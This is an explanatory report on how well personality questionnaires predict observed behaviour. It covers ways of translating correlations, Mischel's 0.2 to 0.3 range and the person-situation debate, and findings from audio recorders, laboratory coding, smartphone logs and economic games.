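# How well self-reports predict behaviour in personality research, and what the human figure says about machines

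## What does a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 between self-report and behaviour mean?

Personality psychology studies the lasting ways in which people differ, and much of it relies on questionnaires. People rate how well statements such as "I am talkative" describe them, and a researcher turns the ratings into a score. Psychologists have long disagreed about how well these scores predict behaviour, most heatedly after Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* appeared in 1968. They usually cite the correlation between the score and some record of behaviour, which is often between 0.2 and 0.3.

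A researcher might use an extraversion questionnaire to predict how many minutes a person talks in a day, as measured by a small recorder clipped to the person's clothes. Extraversion is one of the Big Five, the five broad traits that personality researchers use most (the others are openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism). A trait is a lasting tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way that varies between people. The questionnaire is a self-report, meaning that people describe what they are like or what they do. The minutes are a behavioural measure, a record of what people did that does not rely on their own description. They are also the criterion, the outcome that the self-report is meant to predict.

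Measures of self-report and behaviour both contain error. The recorder may run on an unusually quiet day, and someone who circles a 4 today might have circled a 3 last week. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that reflects stable differences between people. Low reliability in either measure lowers the correlation.

A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely people's scores on two measures follow a straight line. At 1, all the scores lie on a rising line, and at -1 they lie on a falling one. At 0, a straight line is no help in guessing one score from the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that people in a group talk for an average of 180 minutes a day, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 60 minutes. For someone who scores one standard deviation above average on extraversion, the best straight-line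 guess is r standard deviations above average in talking. That is 192 minutes if r is 0.2, 198 if it is 0.3 and 210 if it is 0.5. Real people vary widely around these guesses. At r = 0.3, the standard deviation around the guesses is about 57 minutes, only slightly less than the 60 minutes for guesses made without the questionnaire.

### Three translations of r

So a correlation of 0.3 sounds weak if the task is to predict how one person will behave on a given day. The same correlation can sound even weaker, or much stronger, when it is expressed in other ways.

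| Correlation | Share of variance (r squared) | Pairs in which the higher scorer also talks more | Binomial effect size display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% | 60% against 40% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% | 65% against 35% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 75% against 25% |

The traditional way to interpret a correlation is to square it. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so in the invented group it is 60 × 60, or 3,600 squared minutes. At r = 0.3, the straight-line guesses have a variance of 324, which is 9% of the total (0.3 squared), and the other 91% is scatter. Critics of personality tests have favoured this interpretation, often putting "only" before the percentage.

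Squaring a correlation to get the share of variance explained is mathematically correct, but Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call it "actively misleading" as a way to judge the size of an effect. They use an example from the statistician Richard Darlington, in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins 5 cents if the nickel lands heads and 10 cents if the dime does. Across the four possible outcomes, the nickel correlates with the payoff at 0.447 and the dime at 0.894. Squaring these gives 20% and 80%, which makes the dime seem to matter four times as much, although it is worth only twice as much. The unsquared correlations keep the two-to-one ratio. Ozer made the same objection in *Correlation and the Coefficient of Determination* (1985), arguing that half of a perfect association is 0.5, not 0.707, the number whose square is a half.

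How to interpret the correlation also depends on what produces it. Circling high numbers on a form does not make anybody talk. On the usual view, a trait influences both the answers and the talking. If the trait is the only thing they share, and each reflects it equally well, then at r = 0.3 the trait accounts for 30% of the variance in each, because it correlates √0.3 with each and the product of those two correlations is 0.3. These assumptions are strong and cannot be checked from a single correlation, so 30% cannot be taken as the true figure. The 9% measures only how far the questionnaire reduces squared error in guessing minutes of talking, not how much the trait matters.

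The translation into pairs avoids squared units altogether. Draw two people at random and ask how often the one with the higher extraversion score is also the one who talks more. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived the answer for scores that follow a bell curve on both measures:

probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If one person scores higher than another on a self-report, the chance that they also score higher on the behaviour is 50% when there is no correlation and 60% when the correlation is 0.3. East Carolina University's *CL* illustrates this kind of chance with Karl Pearson's 1896 figures on the heights of fathers and sons, which have a correlation of 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. Most people would say that height runs in families, and would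 probably have guessed a higher number.

The binomial effect size display makes a correlation look the most impressive of the three. Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin introduced it in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (1982). If 100 people score high on extraversion, 100 score low, and exactly 100 of the 200 count as talkative, the display assigns 50 + 100r/2 of the high scorers to the talkative group. At r = 0.3, 65 of the 100 high scorers and 35 of the 100 low scorers are talkative, and the 30-point gap between the two rates equals the correlation. Someone who guessed "talkative" for every high scorer and "quiet" for every low scorer would be right almost twice as often as wrong.

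These 200 people are hypothetical. *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)* (Randolph and Edmondson, 2005) recommends the method for lay audiences and reviews the objections to it. The display assumes that each variable has just two values and that each splits the group in half. Kenneth McGraw objected that readers would mistake an artificial case for the real data. Other critics showed that the distortion grows as the real split moves away from half and half, and Rosenthal conceded that different statistics work better when outcomes are very lopsided. If the behaviour were talking for more than five hours in a day, and 5% of people did so, only ten of the 200 would, and "65 against 35" would not match the real counts.

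The running example raises a further problem because minutes are not a two-valued outcome. Dunlap's formula also gives the chance that a person who is above average on one bell-curve measure is above average on the other. At r = 0.3 this is 60%, where the display gives 65%. The figures differ because cutting continuous scores into "high" and "low" discards information, so two such measures that correlate at 0.3 correlate at only about 0.19 after the cut. Funder and Ozer acknowledge the discrepancy in a footnote and suggest 50 + 100r/3 as a closer approximation for continuous scores. Textbooks tend to leave this out. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from Funder's personality textbook, states that a correlation of 0.40 makes predictions of behaviour right about 70% of the time. When the prediction is whether a behaviour measured in minutes will be above or below average,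 the figure is nearer 63%. The pair translation therefore seems the safest of the three for most of the research on self-report and behaviour, although it too is only approximate where the behaviour does not follow a bell curve.

### Large or small compared with what?

Jacob Cohen's conventions label correlations of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 as small, medium and large. Cohen based them on impression and offered them reluctantly. In *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* (2016), Gignac and Szodorai collected 708 correlations from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. A quarter of the correlations were no higher than 0.11, half were no higher than 0.19, and three quarters were no higher than 0.29. Fewer than 3% reached 0.50. In social psychology, where most studies manipulate the situation, Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota (2003) found an average effect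 equivalent to r = 0.21 in *One Hundred Years of Social Psychology Quantitatively Described*. The standard deviation was 0.15, so roughly two thirds of the effects fell between 0.06 and 0.36.

By that standard, a correlation of 0.2 between extraversion scores and talking would be ordinary, and 0.3 would be at about the cutoff for the top quarter. The standard is probably too high, because journals prefer to publish significant results, which are larger on average, so published averages overstate the true effects.

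Comparisons from outside the laboratory help with the feel of the numbers. Funder and Ozer list several:

- antihistamines and relief from sneezing and a runny nose, 0.11
- ibuprofen and similar drugs and relief from pain, 0.14
- being male and weighing more, 0.26
- height above sea level and average temperature, -0.34
- height and weight among American adults, 0.44

In 1983 they had also re-examined some of the most famous experiments in social psychology, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience and John Darley and Bibb Latané's on bystanders who fail to help. The correlations between situation and behaviour in those experiments ranged from 0.36 to 0.42. A personality correlation of 0.3 is somewhat lower but still comparable, and the experiments became classics partly because their effects were striking.

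Whether a correlation of 0.3 is enough depends on the purpose. Funder and Ozer propose new labels, "somewhat tongue-in-cheek", under which 0.10 is small, 0.20 is medium, 0.30 is large, and 0.40 or more is likely to be an overestimate. Their main argument is that small effects accumulate. Robert Abelson calculated in 1985 that a baseball player's batting skill correlates at only about 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat, but a player has some 550 turns in a season, and over a season skill separates winning teams from losing ones. Effects can also accumulate across people. In a study of 2 million purchases by more than 2,000 people, extraversion correlated at 0.09 with holiday spending, which is too weak to be useful for predicting what one shopper will spend but may well interest a department store.

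Funder and Ozer themselves point out that some effects fade instead of accumulating, because people get used to a repeated stimulus. Primbs et al. (2022) object to a similar defence of small effects by Götz and colleagues because uncritical readers could use it to declare any small effect important. Both points seem logically right to me, so researchers need to show case by case whether an effect accumulates.

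Many of the correlations in this field come from modest samples. With 100 participants and a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.47, which covers everything from a weak effect to a rare, very strong one. Simulations by Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) suggest that correlations stabilise at around 250 participants. A correlation of 0.2 in one small study and 0.3 in another therefore gives no reason to think the results conflict.

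### Prediction, consistency and accuracy

Someone who quotes a correlation of 0.3 as evidence about personality may be talking about any of three different things.

One is whether self-report predicts behaviour: do people with higher extraversion scores talk more? This is the relation that the translations above describe.

Another question is whether behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in another, which can be studied without a questionnaire. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office. Behaviour is consistent in this sense if the people who talk most at the party also talk most in the queue, and a general drop in talking from party to queue doesn't change the correlation between the two. Writers often confuse this question with whether self-reports predict behaviour. W. W. Norton's chapter, for instance, reports that critics of traits applied a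 single ceiling of 0.30 or 0.40 to both. Yet the same number has different implications in the two cases. Suppose that talking at parties and talking in queues correlate at 0.3, only because one trait affects both equally. A perfect measure of that trait could then correlate with either one at up to 0.55, the square root of 0.3. So even when behaviour in one situation only modestly predicts behaviour in another, a good questionnaire could predict either noticeably better.

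A correlation is no evidence of whether people's reports are right in absolute amount. *Effect Sizes and Artifacts* explains that correlations are standardised, so they don't depend on where a measure is centred or how large its units are. Suppose five people talk for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes at a party and afterwards claim 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. They all overstate by half an hour, yet r is exactly 1. It would still be 1 if they had all doubled their true figures. If the same five people instead claimed 40, 10, 30, 50 and 20 minutes, r would be 0 even though the group's average would be exactly right.

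A correlation also doesn't show the size of a difference in real units. Funder and Ozer imagine a population in which years of education and salary correlate almost perfectly, but each extra year adds only one dollar to salary. Likewise, extraversion could correlate strongly with talking whether the most extraverted people talk for two minutes or two hours a day more than the least extraverted.

Most personality questionnaires cannot be checked for absolute accuracy, because a rating of 4 out of 5 for "I am talkative" does not correspond to a specific number of minutes spent talking. To find out whether people overstate how much they talk, a researcher has to ask them how many minutes they talked and subtract the number recorded.

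## Where does the figure of 0.2 to 0.3 come from?

The figure comes from Mischel's 1968 book, but the dispute behind it began forty years earlier with studies of children's behaviour. In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the first results of a five-year study at Teachers College, Columbia University. They gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, apparently with no risk of getting caught, and secretly recorded what the children did. For example, a child might have a chance to take money at a party, during a game or in the classroom. Krahé (1992) reports in *Personality and Social Psychology* that the correlations between the tests ran from -0.003 to 0.312. Knowing that a child had stolen in one setting therefore did little to help predict whether the same child would cheat in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depended mainly on the situation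 and that the children had no stable disposition to be honest or dishonest.

Gordon Allport, an early theorist of traits, disputed this reading in 1937. A child may lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal, because her parents give her plenty of pocket money. She looks inconsistent only to a researcher who has decided that lying and stealing express the same trait. Allport also pointed out that a correlation across a whole sample does not describe any particular child. If half the children behave the same way everywhere and the other half change a great deal, the rank order shifts and the correlation falls, even though half the sample was perfectly consistent. Both objections are fair, but the first creates a problem for trait psychology, because if lying and stealing don't belong together, a single score for "dishonesty" will not predict either well.

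A year after Hartshorne and May, Theodore Newcomb published a study of extraversion among 51 boys at a summer camp. Adults there kept daily records of what each boy did in 21 situations, such as how much of the time he talked at table and how much he worked or played alone. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, and the most common value was zero. According to Mischel's *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004), the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave personality research for social psychology.

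Hartshorne and May, like Newcomb, compared behaviour with behaviour, so their correlations do not measure how well self-reports predict what people do. Under the assumptions of the earlier example about parties and queues, if behaviours correlate with each other at 0.14 on average, a perfect measure of the trait could still correlate at 0.37 with behaviour in any one situation.

### Mischel's "personality coefficient"

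After reviewing research on a wide range of traits, Mischel proposed the name "personality coefficient" for "the correlation between .20 and .30" that researchers persistently found between almost any personality dimension inferred from a questionnaire and almost any outside criterion measured without one. Funder (2009) quotes the passage in *Persons, behaviors and situations*.

The coefficient covers only cases where the second measure comes from something other than the person's own answers, such as the clip-on recorder. If people fill in an extraversion scale and then a second form asking how often they chat with strangers, the two scores may correlate well above 0.3, and Mischel acknowledged that correlations between questionnaires are often much higher. But the same person has answered both forms, with the same self-image and the same tendency to choose high or low numbers.

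Mischel arrived at his range by reading studies and describing what he saw in them, not by meta-analysis, a term the statistician Gene Glass did not coin until 1976. The passage therefore gives no mean, number of studies or margin of error, and its phrase "almost any" covers very different criteria. Mischel also had little to review, because personality research in the 1960s consisted overwhelmingly of questionnaires. Funder credits him with noticing how few data existed to test his own claim.

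Mischel concluded from the low correlations that psychologists had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. Apart from some areas of intellectual functioning, he saw very little support for the idea that people carry a fixed level of a trait from one situation to the next. He did not deny that people stay recognisably the same over the years, and hardly anybody in the debate did. Krahé cites studies in which self-ratings, or ratings by observers, correlated at 0.70 or more over intervals of up to thirty years. Mischel (1968) proposed bringing the situation into the study of personality, with attention to the meaning people have learned to give it.

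Many readers took a much blunter message from Mischel's book. Mischel recalls a student telling him about a question on a state licensing examination that asked which psychologist does not believe in personality, and the correct answer was Mischel. By his account, most personality psychologists read the book as an attempt to destroy their field and exaggerate the power of situations. He rejects the assumption behind that reading, which is that the more the situation matters, the less the person can matter.

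Looking back after 36 years, though, he stood by his 1968 verdict that global traits are "excessively crude, gross units" for describing people. He added that if personality means broad adjectives with no reference to situations, the examiners could keep asking their question. He disowned the claim that people have no lasting individuality. He still regarded the low correlations as correct, and cited half a century of similar findings since Newcomb.

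His alternative was to treat the variation as information. Suppose two people are equally aggressive on average, but one bullies people he has power over and is friendly to people who have power over him, while the other does the reverse. If each pattern recurs month after month, it shows something about the person that an average trait score misses. Mischel (2009) presents a model of personality based on this idea, called the Cognitive-Affective Processing System, as a solution to the problems he had raised in 1968.

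Funder cites a 2008 study by Marc Fournier and colleagues in which the stability of people's overall tendencies was around 0.80, while that of their patterns of variation across situations was about 0.30, a number Funder says "might sound familiar". Comparing the two figures is a little unfair, because a pattern is what remains after subtracting the person's average, and remainders are noisy. Still, the result suggests that adding situations to the description does not by itself make behaviour easy to predict.

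The psychologist Allan Wicker made much the same complaint about attitudes in 1969. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, such as a political party or a minority group, and social psychologists had assumed that attitudes guide what people do. According to Krahé, both Mischel and Wicker objected that researchers lacked evidence linking inner dispositions to observable behaviour. Because the problem appeared in both fields, it is hard to blame on badly written personality tests. It seemed to be a more general problem with predicting particular acts from broad statements, and attitude researchers later worked on it by asking people about the particular act.

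### How a range became a ceiling

Mischel was describing a range that researchers had found, but within a few years psychologists were treating the top of it as a maximum. Even Funder calls 0.30 an upper limit directly after quoting the passage. In 1980 the social psychologist Richard Nisbett raised the supposed limit to 0.40, though Krahé lists the same paper among the radical proposals to give up the concept of traits altogether.

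The ceiling was the first step in a longer argument, known as situationism. Situationists argued that if no measure of personality can predict behaviour at better than 0.30 or 0.40, situations must matter more than traits. They concluded that personality testing is a waste of time and that ordinary people are mistaken when they explain other people's behaviour by character. Lee Ross named this supposed mistake the "fundamental attribution error". Psychologists fought over these claims through the 1970s and early 1980s.

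Defenders of traits first replied that critics had chosen their evidence selectively. W. W. Norton's chapter concedes that this is hard to prove either way, because there are thousands of studies and some behaviours are more consistent than others. People tend to talk about as loudly and gesture about as much in one situation as in another, but how much they try to impress someone depends more on who is there. A reviewer who collected studies of gesturing would therefore report a higher coefficient than one who collected studies of trying to impress people.

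The evidence for consistency also depended on the type of measure. Jack Block sorted the evidence in 1977 and found good support for consistency when observers rated people's personalities, but "extremely erratic" results when researchers used objective tests and laboratory tasks. Situationists preferred the tests because they seemed more objective. Dan Olweus answered in 1980 that in most studies using such tests, researchers had never checked whether the tests gave the same result twice. Trait psychologists could not prove their case with ratings alone either, since a critic could say that the consistency lay in the rater's mind.

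Seymour Epstein, who defended traits, admitted in 1979 that most of the defence so far had been speculation about what researchers would have found if they had done things differently. His own reply was to average behaviour over many occasions. A simpler reply was to accept the number but question whether 0.30 or 0.40 was small.

### Famous experiments as correlations

Funder and Ozer's 1983 re-examination of famous experiments supported that reply. Social psychologists had usually reported these experiments as differences between groups, with a significance test, so readers did not notice how large or small the corresponding correlations were.

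Stanley Milgram ordered participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and varied how isolated the victim was and how close the authority figure stood. *The Effects of the Situation* recounts how John Darley and Bibb Latané put participants in separate rooms for what they thought was a discussion of college life, and varied how many other people each one believed were taking part. When a member of the group seemed to have a seizure, participants were less likely to help if they thought more people were listening. Darley and Daniel Batson sent Princeton seminarians past a man who appeared to need help. According to W. W. Norton's *The Power of the Situation*, those with time to spare usually stopped, while those in a rush rarely did. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was fun, and those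 paid less came to like the task more.

| Experiment | What varied | What the researchers measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festinger and Carlsmith | Size of the payment | Attitude change | -0.36 |
| Darley and Batson | Hurry | Helping | -0.39 |
| Darley and Latané | Number of bystanders | Helping | -0.38 |
| Milgram | Isolation of the victim | Obedience | 0.42 |
| Milgram | Closeness of the authority | Obedience | 0.36 |

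These numbers weaken the second step of the situationist argument, because anyone who dismisses traits for correlating at no more than 0.40 with behaviour would have to dismiss Milgram's variations too. They also show a mistake in the debate's arithmetic. At r = 0.3, a questionnaire leaves 91% of the variance in behaviour unexplained, and situationists tended to attribute that 91% to the situation without measuring its effect. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.3 with some behaviour and an experimental manipulation at 0.4, and the two are unrelated, as they should be under random assignment. If their effects simply add, they explain 9% and 16% of the variance, which leaves 75% explained by neither.

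There are good reasons to doubt that the comparison shows traits are strong. The correlation from an experiment depends on the conditions that the researcher chose to compare. If Darley and Batson had made one group of seminarians much more hurried, the effect of hurry would presumably have been larger. Researchers set the spread of hurry in an experiment, but they mostly have to take the spread of people's extraversion scores as given. So 0.39 is the effect of the particular difference in hurry that Darley and Batson created, and the table cannot be used to rank situations in general against traits in general.

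The correlations of 0.42 and 0.36 also understate what the situation as a whole did to Milgram's participants. People were startled by how many participants obeyed at all. Milgram himself stressed the step-by-step procedure, in which each shock was only slightly stronger than the last, so a person who had not stopped at one level had little reason to stop at the next. A correlation reflects only what differs between cases, and this procedure was the same in the conditions that Funder and Ozer compared. It therefore adds nothing to either correlation, however much it did to produce obedience.

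Darley and Batson's experiment also provides a little evidence against traits. They had measured the seminarians' religious outlook, and those measures did not predict who stopped. One modest experiment with a narrow set of questionnaires shows little about traits in general, but it measured both traits and situation for the same people, and the situation was the better predictor.

The comparison fits better with the view that any single cause tends to correlate modestly with a single piece of behaviour. Funder and Ozer had chosen classic studies. Richard and colleagues found a lower average for social psychology as a whole, 0.21, which lies within Mischel's range. If behaviour has many independent causes, none of them can correlate very highly with it, whether they come from the person or the surroundings. This is enough to refute the claim that traits are trivial compared with situations,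 but it doesn't support using a questionnaire to forecast one person's behaviour on one occasion.

The debate has since died down, and Roberts (2022) reports that most researchers came to see both extremes as unwarranted. People still use the figure, often without the conditions that Mischel attached to it.

Mischel's range is an informal summary of the studies available in 1968, most of which related a broad questionnaire to whatever outside measure the researchers had. It is not a constant that every study estimates with some error, and the correlation may well fall outside it with a different behaviour or a better record of the same one. Nor does mathematics limit the correlation to 0.3 or 0.4. If both measures were perfect and a behaviour depended on one trait alone, in a straight line, the correlation would be 1. W. W. Norton's chapter mentions a 1993 review by Deniz Ones and colleagues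 in which certain tests predicted job performance at 0.41 on average, which would be unlikely if 0.40 were a true ceiling. This evidence is less direct than it sounds, because Ones and colleagues corrected the figure for statistical artefacts and relied on supervisors' ratings of performance.

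## What do studies find when they observe behaviour directly?

Supervisors' ratings are opinions about what an employee does, but personality researchers seldom have a more direct measure of behaviour. For their 2007 paper, *Psychology as the Science of Self-Reports and Finger Movements*, Baumeister, Vohs and Funder looked for behaviour in the January 2006 issue of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, the leading journal in both fields. None of its 38 studies observed behaviour directly, unless one counts a study in which participants chose, from photographs of two people, which one should give the final interview. In another study, participants crossed out every letter e on a printed page. Nearly all the other measures were ratings. In the previous issue, 2 of 38 studies observed behaviour directly. One recorded the moves people made in a negotiation, and the other filmed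 couples having a disagreement.

Baumeister and colleagues then coded 304 studies that the journal had published between 1966 and 2006. They counted a study if any part of it involved behaviour, even if participants took a test and got feedback on it. About half the studies qualified in 1966 and more did in 1976, but the share dropped sharply by 1986 and kept falling. One large project in personality psychology set out to compare how well several personality inventories predicted behaviour, but measured the behaviour with another questionnaire.

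Observing people is slow and expensive, so a study that finds nothing wastes a lot of work. The journal had also begun to favour articles that reported several studies, which are much easier to run with questionnaires. Ethics boards may object to measuring how much people eat but not to asking what they would eat.

What people say they would do can differ from what they do. In 1975 West and Brown staged an accident in which a victim asked passers-by for money to pay for medical care. They also asked people to imagine the situation and say how much they would give. These people said they would give fairly generously, but real donations averaged barely over 10 cents in some conditions. The victim's attractiveness affected the real donations but had no significant effect on the imagined ones.

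### Sound recorders in daily life

The clip-on recorder in the running example is a real device, the Electronically Activated Recorder, which Matthias Mehl and colleagues introduced in 2001. It switches on for less than a minute at a time, several times an hour, and the wearer cannot tell when it is recording. Research assistants later listen to the recordings and note what the person was doing.

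In 2008 Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, used a wearable audio recorder to check how well 79 students knew their own habits. The students rated how much they did each of 20 things, such as arguing, singing or watching television, compared with the average person. They then wore the recorder from Friday to Tuesday. It ran for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes and produced about 300 usable recordings per student. Ten assistants coded the recordings, and a student's score for each behaviour was the percentage of their recordings in which it occurred.

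Students' self-ratings correlated with the recordings at 0.26 on average. The correlation was highest for watching television (0.55), followed by listening to music (0.40) and talking on the phone (0.37). It was much lower for time spent outdoors (0.11) or in class (0.07), and close to zero for talking to people one-on-one (-0.06).

This average falls within Mischel's range, but it comes from a different kind of self-report. The students rated how often they did specific things, such as arguing, so the study tested whether people know how much they argue rather than whether a trait score predicts arguing. The design probably lowered the correlations in some ways. For instance, the students compared themselves with "the average person", and two students who argue equally often may picture different averages. The design may also have raised the correlations, because students who had just described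 themselves as talkative could have made a point of talking.

The average also covers only audible behaviour. Vazire and Mehl dropped reading because their coders could not agree on when someone was doing it, and sport and sleep because students took the recorder off during both.

The largest test of trait scores with this device, *'Personality in Its Natural Habitat' Revisited* (Tackman, Baranski and colleagues, 2020), pooled four groups totalling 462 people: adults in a meditation trial, partners of women with breast cancer, people who had recently separated from a spouse, and older adults in an ageing study. Everyone completed a Big Five questionnaire and wore the recorder for up to six days. Assistants coded 44 behaviours, and a computer program sorted the transcribed words into 74 further measures, such as the share of swear words.

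In the study, extraversion correlated with time spent talking at 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.29), which is the correlation used as an example throughout this report. It correlated with the number of words spoken at 0.28. Extraverts also expressed more affection (0.22), gossiped more (0.19) and laughed more (0.14).

Neuroticism had the most statistically significant correlations with the measures (51), followed by extraversion (36), conscientiousness (28), openness (26) and agreeableness (22). Chance would produce about six for each trait. People high in neuroticism spent more time blaming others (0.31), the only correlation in the full sample to pass 0.30. They also swore more and expressed more anger. Conscientious people swore less (-0.17) and blamed others less (-0.19).

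Some results made little sense. Agreeable people spent less time outdoors (-0.17), a stronger link than the one between agreeableness and expressing gratitude (0.13). Conscientious people spent more time eating and drinking.

Tackman and colleagues wanted their results to describe a broad population, so they did not adjust for differences between the four groups. Some of the correlations may therefore be due to age or circumstances. The average age was 34 in the youngest group and 76 in the oldest. If older people score lower on neuroticism and also swear less, neuroticism will correlate with swearing in the pooled data even if the two are unrelated among people of the same age. Similarly, people going through a separation may have more reason than most to feel anxious and to blame someone.

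An earlier study with the same device shows how misleading a small sample can be. In 2006 Mehl and two colleagues recorded 96 students for two days and reported links between traits and behaviour. Tackman and colleagues could check 20 of these links and replicated eight. Three of the four for extraversion replicated, but only one of the six for agreeableness did. Almost all the links that replicated were weaker than before, and the link between neuroticism and words spoken changed direction.

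### Coded behaviour in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can put everyone in the same situation and film it, so differences in where people spend their time do not affect the results. For *Do People Know How They Behave?* (1998), Gosling, John and colleagues filmed 90 business students in a 40-minute group discussion. Afterwards the students reported how often they had performed each act on a list, and observers counted the same acts from the tapes.

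Agreement between the students and the observers varied greatly from one act to the next, even though everyone was reporting on a single conversation that had just ended. According to Vazire and Mehl, for example, the students were accurate about telling jokes but not about interrupting others. The students also tended to describe their behaviour too favourably, especially if they were narcissistic.

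Other laboratory studies have asked for general descriptions of people and then coded how those people behaved. Vazire and Mehl cite a 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues in which self-reports correlated with coded behaviour at 0.28 on average. In a 1993 study by Levesque and Kenny, self-ratings correlated with extraverted behaviour at 0.39. In *Predicting Actual Behavior From the Explicit and Implicit Self-Concept of Personality* (2009), Back, Schmukle and Egloff also found that self-reported extraversion predicted how sociably people behaved, as several other laboratory studies have.

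Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews*, had students answer six interview questions on video, for one to two minutes each. One version of the interview, with 55 participants, covered situations at work, such as leading discussion in a new team. Another, with 33 participants, covered personal life, and 30 people did both. The students also completed a questionnaire based on HEXACO, a six-trait model that includes honesty-humility. Four trained observers watched the videos and rated how strongly each person expressed each trait.

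In the work interviews, self-reports correlated with the observers' ratings at 0.41 for extraversion and 0.33 for agreeableness. The other four correlations were not significant after correction for the number of tests. None of the six correlations in the personal interviews was significant either, although extraversion again had the highest, at 0.34.

Those samples are too small to support strong conclusions. With 55 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.37. With 33 people, the true correlation would have to be 0.47 for the same chance of detection. Only large estimates can reach significance in samples this small, so the significant ones are likely to be too high. The confidence interval for the extraversion correlation in the work interviews ran from 0.16 to 0.61.

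The observers were also giving impressions rather than counting acts, and they did not always agree with each other. The reliability of their averaged ratings in the work interviews ranged from 0.27 for emotionality to 0.65 for agreeableness. Their ratings of a person's agreeableness correlated at 0.84 with their own ratings of how supportive and cooperative that person was. The shared source may have raised this correlation, as it may when one person fills in two questionnaires.

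### Phones and economic games

Smartphones can log behaviour for weeks without anyone having to listen to recordings. In one sample of 633 people, researchers found links between the Big Five and sensor records of physical activity, social behaviour and phone use.

For *Predicting Personality from Patterns of Behavior Collected with Smartphones* (2020), Stachl and colleagues logged 624 volunteers' phones for 30 days, including calls, music, app use and movement. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict questionnaire scores from the logs, rather than using questionnaires to predict behaviour. The model's predictions correlated with the actual scores at a median of 0.37 for the broad traits. It predicted extraversion well and agreeableness poorly.

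This 0.37 is not comparable with the 0.20 for extraversion and talking, because it comes from a mixture of many behaviours, which the model weighted to match the questionnaire as closely as possible. Any one of those behaviours would usually correlate less strongly with the trait. The result therefore shows how much information about personality a month of phone use contains, rather than how well a questionnaire would predict a single behaviour, such as how many calls someone makes.

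Economic games measure a narrower kind of behaviour. In the dictator game, a player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet combined 770 studies of such games in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (2020). The correlations between broad traits and generous or cooperative choices were about 0.2 at most. Honesty-humility was among the best predictors, while extraversion had almost no relation to what people chose. A single choice in a game may be an unreliable measure, so these correlations could understate the influence of the trait.

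| Kind of behaviour | Study | Sample | Typical correlation | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday acts, compared with self-ratings of the same acts | Vazire and Mehl | 79 | 0.26 | Watching television (0.55) | Talking one-on-one (-0.06) |
| Everyday acts and word use | Tackman and colleagues | 462 | 0.16, counting only significant results | Neuroticism, extraversion | Agreeableness |
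| Acts in a group discussion, compared with reports of the same acts | Gosling and colleagues | 90 | Varied greatly by act | Telling jokes | Interrupting |
| Answers to questions about work, as rated by observers | Zhang and Chang | 55 | Two of six significant | Extraversion (0.41), agreeableness (0.33) | The other four traits |
| Answers to questions about personal life, as rated by observers | Zhang and Chang | 33 | None of six significant | Extraversion (0.34, not significant) | The other five traits |
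| Phone use, with traits predicted from behaviour | Stachl and colleagues | 624 | 0.37 | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
| Choices in economic games | Thielmann and colleagues | 770 studies | About 0.2 at most | Honesty-humility | Extraversion |

### Why extraversion usually does best

In most of these studies, self-reports predict behaviour best for extraversion, and one reason is that other people can see and hear it. Gosling and colleagues found that agreement between self-reports and observers depended partly on how observable an act was. They contrast sitting at the head of the table, which anyone can code from a video, with appearing cooperative in order to get one's way, which depends on a motive that a camera cannot record.

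How well self-ratings predicted behaviour also depended on how common the behaviour was. A rare behaviour hardly varies between people over a few days, so there is little for a questionnaire to predict. The students who wore the recorder were on the phone in 4% of their recordings, or about 12 out of 300. They were crying in 0.1%, which is less than one recording per student. Most of them would have scored zero for crying whatever they were like, and the self-ratings correlated with recorded crying at only 0.18.

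Agreeable acts also often need an opportunity. In Ozer and Buss's 1991 study of married couples, one act on the list was letting someone cut into a parking space. A generous driver may go months without a chance to do that, while an extravert can talk to almost anyone. The couples agreed fairly well about how often each partner had performed extraverted acts, but much less well about agreeable ones.

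The questionnaires probably also explain some of the difference between traits. Most of Tackman and colleagues' participants completed an extraversion scale that includes the item "Is talkative", which is almost a direct description of what the recorder measures. The openness scale has items such as being "a deep thinker", and a recorder can't pick up thinking. Nearly nine in ten of the significant correlations for openness were with measures of word use, not with anything the assistants had coded. The older adults also took a questionnaire with only two items per trait. The two extraversion items correlated reasonably well, but those for agreeableness and openness did not, which would have weakened the results for those two traits.

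This explanation does not fit all the findings. Vazire and Mehl found no significant link between how observable a behaviour was and how accurately people rated themselves on it, though 20 behaviours are too few to settle the matter. Talking one-on-one is among the most observable behaviours and occurred in 9% of recordings, yet self-ratings were least accurate for it. Neuroticism, which psychologists usually consider hard to see from outside, had more correlates in daily life than extraversion did. Several days of recordings will include complaints and arguments that people would keep out of a filmed interview.

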